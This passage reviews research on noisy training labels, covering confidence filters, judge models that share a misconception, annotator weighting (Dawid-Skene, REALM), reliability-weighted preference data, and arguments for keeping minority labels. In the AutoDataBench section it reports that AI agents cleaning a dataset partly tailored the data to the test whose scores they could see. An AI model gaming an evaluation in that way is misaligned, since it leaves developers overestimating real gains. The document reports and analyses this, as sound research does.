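| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.5 |

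The single filter did worse than no filter on three of the four datasets. The model's confidence behaves differently on names than on other words, which make up most of a text, so a shared threshold removed many correct labels and kept wrong ones. Using two separate thresholds at once also failed because together they removed too much.

The best filter for each dataset gained 0.8 to 2.0 points. But to choose it, a developer needs some checked labels to find out which kind of error is most common. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the filter for missed names as the default. It gained about a point on three datasets and lost 0.2 on NoiseBench.

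Another trial used a filter that was given the exact list of wrong labels in NoiseBench. Training with this filter scored close to training on clean labels, so ignoring wrong labels would work very well if the model could identify them. Errors that a model memorises easily are hard to recognise from its confidence, and a practical filter misses many of them.

### AI agents that clean a dataset

Current models can build training sets as well as score examples. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models about 40,000 demonstrations of function calling, in which a model turns a request into a command for another program. The researchers had planted seven kinds of error, including wrong arguments and commands that didn't match the request, and didn't tell the models what the errors were. Each model worked as an agent, writing code and using a smaller model to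 build a training set of up to 16,000 examples. Each agent could train and test a small Qwen model up to 20 times.

| Training data | Test the agents could see | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample with errors | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Clean reference | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| Cleaned by agents | 80.8–82.0 | 57.3–59.4 |

The agents recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on the test whose scores they could see, and some slightly beat the clean reference. They recovered about 40% to 85% of the lost accuracy on the hidden test. The difference suggests the agents partly tailored the data to the visible test. A developer who judges a cleaned dataset by the benchmark that guided the cleaning will therefore overestimate the improvement.

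These are the best results of any recent trial here, but they don't show how much removing errors contributed, because the agents could also repair examples, write new ones and change the mix of categories. In one run, GLM-5.2 found that wrong arguments were limiting the scores. It converted numbers stored as text and left alone identifiers that only looked wrong. Function calls also suit this work because code can check much of a call against the program's specification, whereas medical advice has no such specification.

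### When the judge makes the same mistake

A filter can lower the noise rate and still leave the most harmful errors in place. Suppose 500 of 10,000 demonstrations are wrong. Half are random slips, and half repeat a misconception that the filter's judge shares. The judge catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the shared errors, and it also rejects 5% of the good responses. After filtering, 9,275 demonstrations remain, and 250 of them are wrong. The noise rate has fallen from 5% to 2.7%, but the shared errors have fallen only from 2.5% to 2.4% of the dataset, and they now make up 90% of the remaining errors.

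The filter can also make the model less accurate on the topic of the misconception. Suppose 100 demonstrations answer questions about adults under 50 kg: 55 correctly mention that the person may need less paracetamol, and 45 give the standard limit of eight tablets. A judge that wrongly applies the standard limit to everyone rejects 30 of the correct answers and five of the wrong ones. That leaves 25 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so filtering would change the model's answer under greedy decoding from right to wrong.

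None of these trials planted a mistake that the judge was known to share. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who repeatedly updated the reference model. As they did so, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1, while its MMLU score fell from 57.3 to 56.2. They compare this to the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer, because a reference model that is weak in an area picks worse tokens there and then trains on them.

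They also tried a stronger reference model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored much higher on MMLU than the usual reference, but the 3B model trained on its selections did no better there. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, the stronger model did unusually poorly, scoring 21.6 against the usual reference's 41.2. This weakness carried over to the model trained on its selections, which scored 39.2, compared with 52.6 for the model trained on the usual reference's selections.

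A second judge can make the same mistake as the first, so a developer also has to check some of the rejected and accepted responses against an outside source. The accepted sample should include the most predictable responses from each template, since responses that repeat an error can get the best scores in the dataset.

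## Trials of weighting annotators and keeping disagreement

When several people label the same questions, their labels provide evidence about who tends to be wrong. Some methods use this evidence to give careful annotators more weight. Critics object that on questions of toxicity, safety or politics, an annotator who often disagrees with the majority may not be wrong.

### When the vote is worse than the best annotator

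Suppose three annotators independently judge whether two medicines are safe to take together. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, if A and exactly one other are right, or if B and C are right and A is wrong:

$$0.9\times0.6\times0.6 \;+\; 0.9\times(2\times0.6\times0.4) \;+\; 0.1\times0.6\times0.6 \;=\; 0.792$$

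The vote is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore B and C. If B and C were each right 80% of the time, the vote would be right 92.8% of the time and would beat A.

A weighted vote works in both cases. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common and errors are independent, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 0.41 at 60%. Two annotators at 60% have a combined weight of 0.82 and cannot overrule one at 90%, while two at 80% have 2.77 and can. An annotator who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their label counts as a vote for the opposite label.

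To set these weights, the developer has to know how accurate each annotator is, which normally means having the right answers already.

### Estimating answers and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where the true response to a question may not be available. Their method has three steps:

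1. Guess the answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error.
3. Use those error rates to make better guesses, then return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

The guesses are probabilities. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of questions whose true answer is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $k$ when the truth is $t$. If annotator $j$ gave question $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, the probability that its true answer is $t$ is

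$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

Step 2 sets $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ to the share of questions with true answer $t$ that annotator $j$ labelled $k$, weighting each question by $\gamma_{it}$. It sets $\pi_t$ to the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all questions.

Suppose A, B and C answer 100 questions. On average, all three agree on 34, A disagrees with both others on 18, and B and C each do so on 24. B and C therefore agree on 52 questions, but each agrees with A on 58. Those agreement rates are the only clue that A is the best annotator. The table uses a simplified version of the method, which gives each annotator a single accuracy and assumes "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common.

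| Round | Probability that A is right when B and C both disagree | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 0% | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | 31% | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | 45% | 77% | 66% |
| 7 | 51% | 77% | 64% |
| Final | 80% | 90% | 60% |

From round 7 onwards, the method uses A's answers to the 18 disputed questions, and its estimates eventually reach the true accuracies. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

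The method depends on annotators making errors independently. As with Snorkel's labelling functions, shared mistakes can mislead it. If B and C both took the same wrong answer from a chatbot, for instance, A would look like the careless one. The method also needs several labels per question to compare.

### REALM

REALM, the 2026 method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, estimates annotators' skill while it trains the model, so it works even when each question has only one label. It still has to know who gave each label. It blends the model's prediction with a uniform guess, so if the model gives annotator $i$'s label a probability of $p$ on a question with $K$ options, the blended probability is

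$$\beta_i\,p + (1-\beta_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the annotator's expertise. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all labels, and adjusts the model and the $\beta_i$ at the same time.

Differentiating the loss shows what the formula does. Compared with ordinary training, each label's pull on the model is multiplied by

$$r = \frac{\beta_i\,p}{\beta_i\,p + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

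Suppose a paracetamol question has four options and the model gives "ten tablets" a probability of 0.03. If an annotator with $\beta$ = 0.95 chooses that option, $r$ is 0.70, so the label keeps most of its weight. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $r$ is 0.01 and the label has almost no effect on the model. The model's own predictions are the standard for judging annotators, since an annotator's $\beta$ rises when the model gives their label a probability above $1/K$ and falls when the probability is lower.

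Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real crowd labels, using the 250-million and 780-million-parameter versions of the language model Flan-T5. They trained on either one label per item or all of each item's labels. The table shows accuracy for the smaller model.

| Dataset | One label: plain training | One label: REALM | All labels: plain training | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
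|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit (control) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

On the first three datasets, REALM did best in all 12 configurations, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points. The average lead was 4.2 points with one label per item and 1.6 points with all the labels. Majority vote did worse than plain training on toxicity and film reviews.

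The control dataset, GoEmotions, comes from 82 trained raters of similar skill, so REALM should have no advantage there. Its results stayed within 0.4 points of the best alternative, which supports the idea that its gains on other datasets came from differences between annotators.

The gains are probably larger than a developer would usually see, because the researchers trained on labels from only the best and worst annotators in each dataset, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 for personal attacks. An ordinary workforce also has many annotators of middling quality.

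### Simulated annotators

The researchers also simulated annotators for five sets of multiple-choice questions, usually three annotators with accuracies such as 90%, 10% and 10%. REALM beat plain training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. In the 135 configurations that used a single dataset, it was significantly better in 99 and significantly worse in four. It also ranked the annotators correctly but tended to underrate the weak ones.

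The largest gain, an average of 17.3 points for the largest model with this mix of annotators, falls to 9.0 points without PIQA. Each PIQA question has two options, so an annotator who is right 10% of the time picks the one wrong option the other 90% of the time. Two of the three simulated annotators were this inaccurate. Plain training taught the largest model to prefer the wrong option, with 26% accuracy, compared with 76% under REALM.

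REALM probably avoided the reversal because Flan-T5 already tended to favour the right answers and so gave more weight to the good annotator. When the researchers raised the number of bad annotators to nine, against one good one, the 250-million-parameter model scored only 43.6% on PIQA. A model that makes the same mistake as its weaker annotators might likewise learn to give little weight to the annotator who is right.

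One test simulated annotators with systematic errors, where each annotator's wrong answers were always a fixed number of places after the right one. With one good annotator out of three, REALM still gained 8 to 13 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 10 to 11 points on a set of riddles.

The same test is flawed on two other datasets, PIQA and PubMedQA. The published formula creates one simulated annotator's errors by shifting the correct answer two places, and another's by shifting it three. PIQA questions have two options, so a two-place shift leads back to the correct answer, as does a three-place shift on PubMedQA's three-option questions. Some of the "errors" were therefore correct labels. That would explain why plain training scored exactly the same on PIQA whatever mix of annotator skills the researchers simulated. It may also explain why plain training beat REALM seven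 times on PubMedQA, since all seven cases involved these "errors".

REALM doesn't yet work for written responses, because it needs a fixed list of possible answers to compare the model's prediction with the label and to define a uniform guess. A developer could still use it on the judgements that decide which demonstrations to keep, such as accept or reject, but Ghiasvand and colleagues warn that expertise is hardest to estimate when there are only two options. REALM also gives each annotator one score per task, so it can't represent someone who knows painkillers well and antidepressants badly.

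### Reliability in preference ratings

The next results come from preference data rather than demonstrations, but they are relevant because several reviewers of the same demonstration can disagree in the same way. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to votes for response A, response B or a tie. They dropped every pair it judged a tie and weighted the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agreed.

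Let $P$ be the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, ignoring ties. The weight on a pair is

$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right), \qquad s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Unanimous votes give $s$ = 1 and an even split gives $s$ = 0. With $\lambda$ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. No setting takes an evenly split pair below 0.5, so the weighting is mild.

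Huang and colleagues added the method to three ways of training on preferences, using two models and two datasets. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. When Llama 3 8B was trained with direct preference optimisation on the MultiPref dataset, the method raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 37.5% without the agreement weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates, so most of the gain came from re-estimating which response was better.

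Some of that gain may come from leaving out contested pairs. The share of pairs judged a tie rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Removing the pairs annotators said they were least sure about helped less, giving a rate of 36.1%.

The reliability scores need careful interpretation. The lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had rated very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person. Ratings in the same position may come from different people, so a low score may not measure any one person's reliability.

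### The case for keeping the minority label

Weighting annotators by reliability assumes that an annotator who often disagrees with the others is often wrong. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that many questions about language have several defensible answers. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. In her account, aggregating the labels discards this variation along with the annotators' mistakes.

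The objection is strongest when the outvoted annotators belong to the group that a comment attacks. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. About 74% of the annotators were white, so a random panel of five would have a non-white majority about 11% of the time. If non-white annotators see a threat that others miss, majority vote will usually record no threat. Weighting by reliability could make this worse, because being outvoted lowers those annotators' scores and reduces their influence on the next comment.

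Gordon and colleagues measured how well models predicted individual annotators' ratings. A standard model was off by 0.87 points on average for white annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. Their own model, which predicts each annotator separately, reduced the errors to 0.60 and 0.65. The developer chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, and the system repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and reports the median jury's verdict. When online moderators chose the juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied, and 14% of the classifications changed.

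That 14% shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new classifications are better. The results are also a reason not to treat a group as having one opinion. Using only an annotator's group memberships reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, while adding the annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority voting can also produce contradictory labels even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose 40% of annotators always find a certain phrase hateful and 60% never do. If three random annotators judge each post containing the phrase, the majority label will be "hateful" for about 35% of the posts and "acceptable" for the rest. The model is then trained on opposite labels for the same phrase.

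Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a version of BERT with a separate output for each annotator. On 27,665 posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, taking the majority of the 18 predictions gave an F1 score of 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Both scores measure agreement with the majority label, so keeping the disagreement in training helped the model predict even the majority label. On GoEmotions, the separate outputs did better for only two of six emotions, or four of six after the researchers excluded annotators with few labels. Most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

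### The same dispute in language models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the idea on language models, again using ratings rather than demonstrations. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity by about 53% more than majority vote did.

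This is the most direct evidence that aggregation can make a language model worse, but the comparison may not isolate the effect of keeping disagreement. Each response had about three ratings, and a majority vote turns them into one, so the models trained on majority labels may have had less data. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent minority views better. Agreement was low within each demographic group compared (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect), so a model trained on one group's ratings still averages over many opinions.

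*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that reward models and safety classifiers become overconfident on disputed cases because training presents a value judgement as a fact. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, since its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in one dataset. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, goes much further and calls majority vote a primary site of demographic discrimination. That claim is too strong for questions with a checkable answer, where a vote that removes a wrong answer such as "80 tablets" doesn't remove anyone's perspective.

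### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree about whether a question has one right answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues limit their claim to disagreement that reflects how reliably annotators match a reference label. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, but describe it as a statistical summary, not the only correct answer. Plank accepts that some labels are errors and says that separating them from useful variation remains an open problem.

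Weighting annotators by reliability is clearly the better approach for a question with a correct answer, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol. But when annotators judge whether a joke about a religion is acceptable, a reliability score mostly measures how close each one is to the majority. REALM's tests include such cases. A Wikipedia annotator with a stricter idea of what counts as a personal attack would agree less often with the reference label and so get a lower score, even if they applied their standard carefully.

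GoEmotions shows that low agreement doesn't always mean low skill. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.27 for the GoEmotions raters, but Ghiasvand and colleagues used the same raters as their evenly skilled control. When skilled raters disagree this much, the cause is more likely to be the question than the raters.

Keeping every annotator's view is harder in instruction tuning than in classification, because a model trained on both answers and refusals to a sensitive question may answer some users and refuse others for no apparent reason. Gordon and colleagues avoid this by specifying which annotator their model should predict. Ordinary demonstrations don't identify the annotator, so the developer has to choose a policy, and a record of the disagreement helps only if someone consults it before that choice.

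### Telling a careless annotator from a dissenting one

The usual three labels per item can't show whether annotators hold different views or one of them made a mistake. If three annotators share the same view but each independently mislabels 10% of yes-or-no items, they will still split two to one on 27% of them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges this limit in its own data, where a lone dissenter may have misread the post. The paper recommends larger pools of annotators and information about their backgrounds.

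*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. Better training helps only with misunderstandings. Ambiguity calls for a clearer policy, and differences in values call for a decision about whose views to include. Ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing one group's reading of it.

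One method fits a simple model to each annotator's past labels. The model checks a text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and learns which of them lead that annotator to call the text unsafe. When the annotators were language models, these simple models predicted their labels with over 80% accuracy. A developer can then compare annotators' apparent rules and see, for instance, that one person is reacting to the user's question when the task was to judge the response. However, the rules describe only how someone labels, and two people with different values can follow the same rule.

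Three further kinds of data would help:

| | Same item again weeks later | Questions with known answers | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless annotator | Often changes the label | Fails many | Vague, or don't fit the label |
| Annotator who misread the guidelines | Repeats the label | Fails where the misread rule applies | Cite a rule that isn't in the policy |
| Dissenting annotator | Repeats the label | Passes | Fit the policy but weigh a harm differently |

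**Repeated items** measure whether annotators agree with themselves. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is right 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, gives the same label twice only 52% of the time. A dissenter with a settled view should give the same label nearly every time. But someone who has misread the scale is just as consistent, so repetition can reveal carelessness but can't prove that a label is legitimate.

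Known-answer questions fill part of that gap. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, an annotator with 90% accuracy has about a 96% chance of passing, and one with 60% accuracy has about a 5% chance. The answers have to come from an outside source, because if the developer takes them from an earlier majority vote, annotators will fail for disagreeing with the majority. The questions should also be about as hard as the real task, since easy attention checks won't expose annotators who guess only on hard cases.

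**Written reasons** can show whether an annotator misread a rule or made a different judgement, which labels alone often can't show. Oesterling and colleagues warn that reasons add a lot of work and can be unreliable, because people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. A developer could therefore ask for reasons only on disputed items, starting with the annotators who give the same label when shown an item again and who pass the known-answer questions, since their dissent is the least likely to be a mistake.
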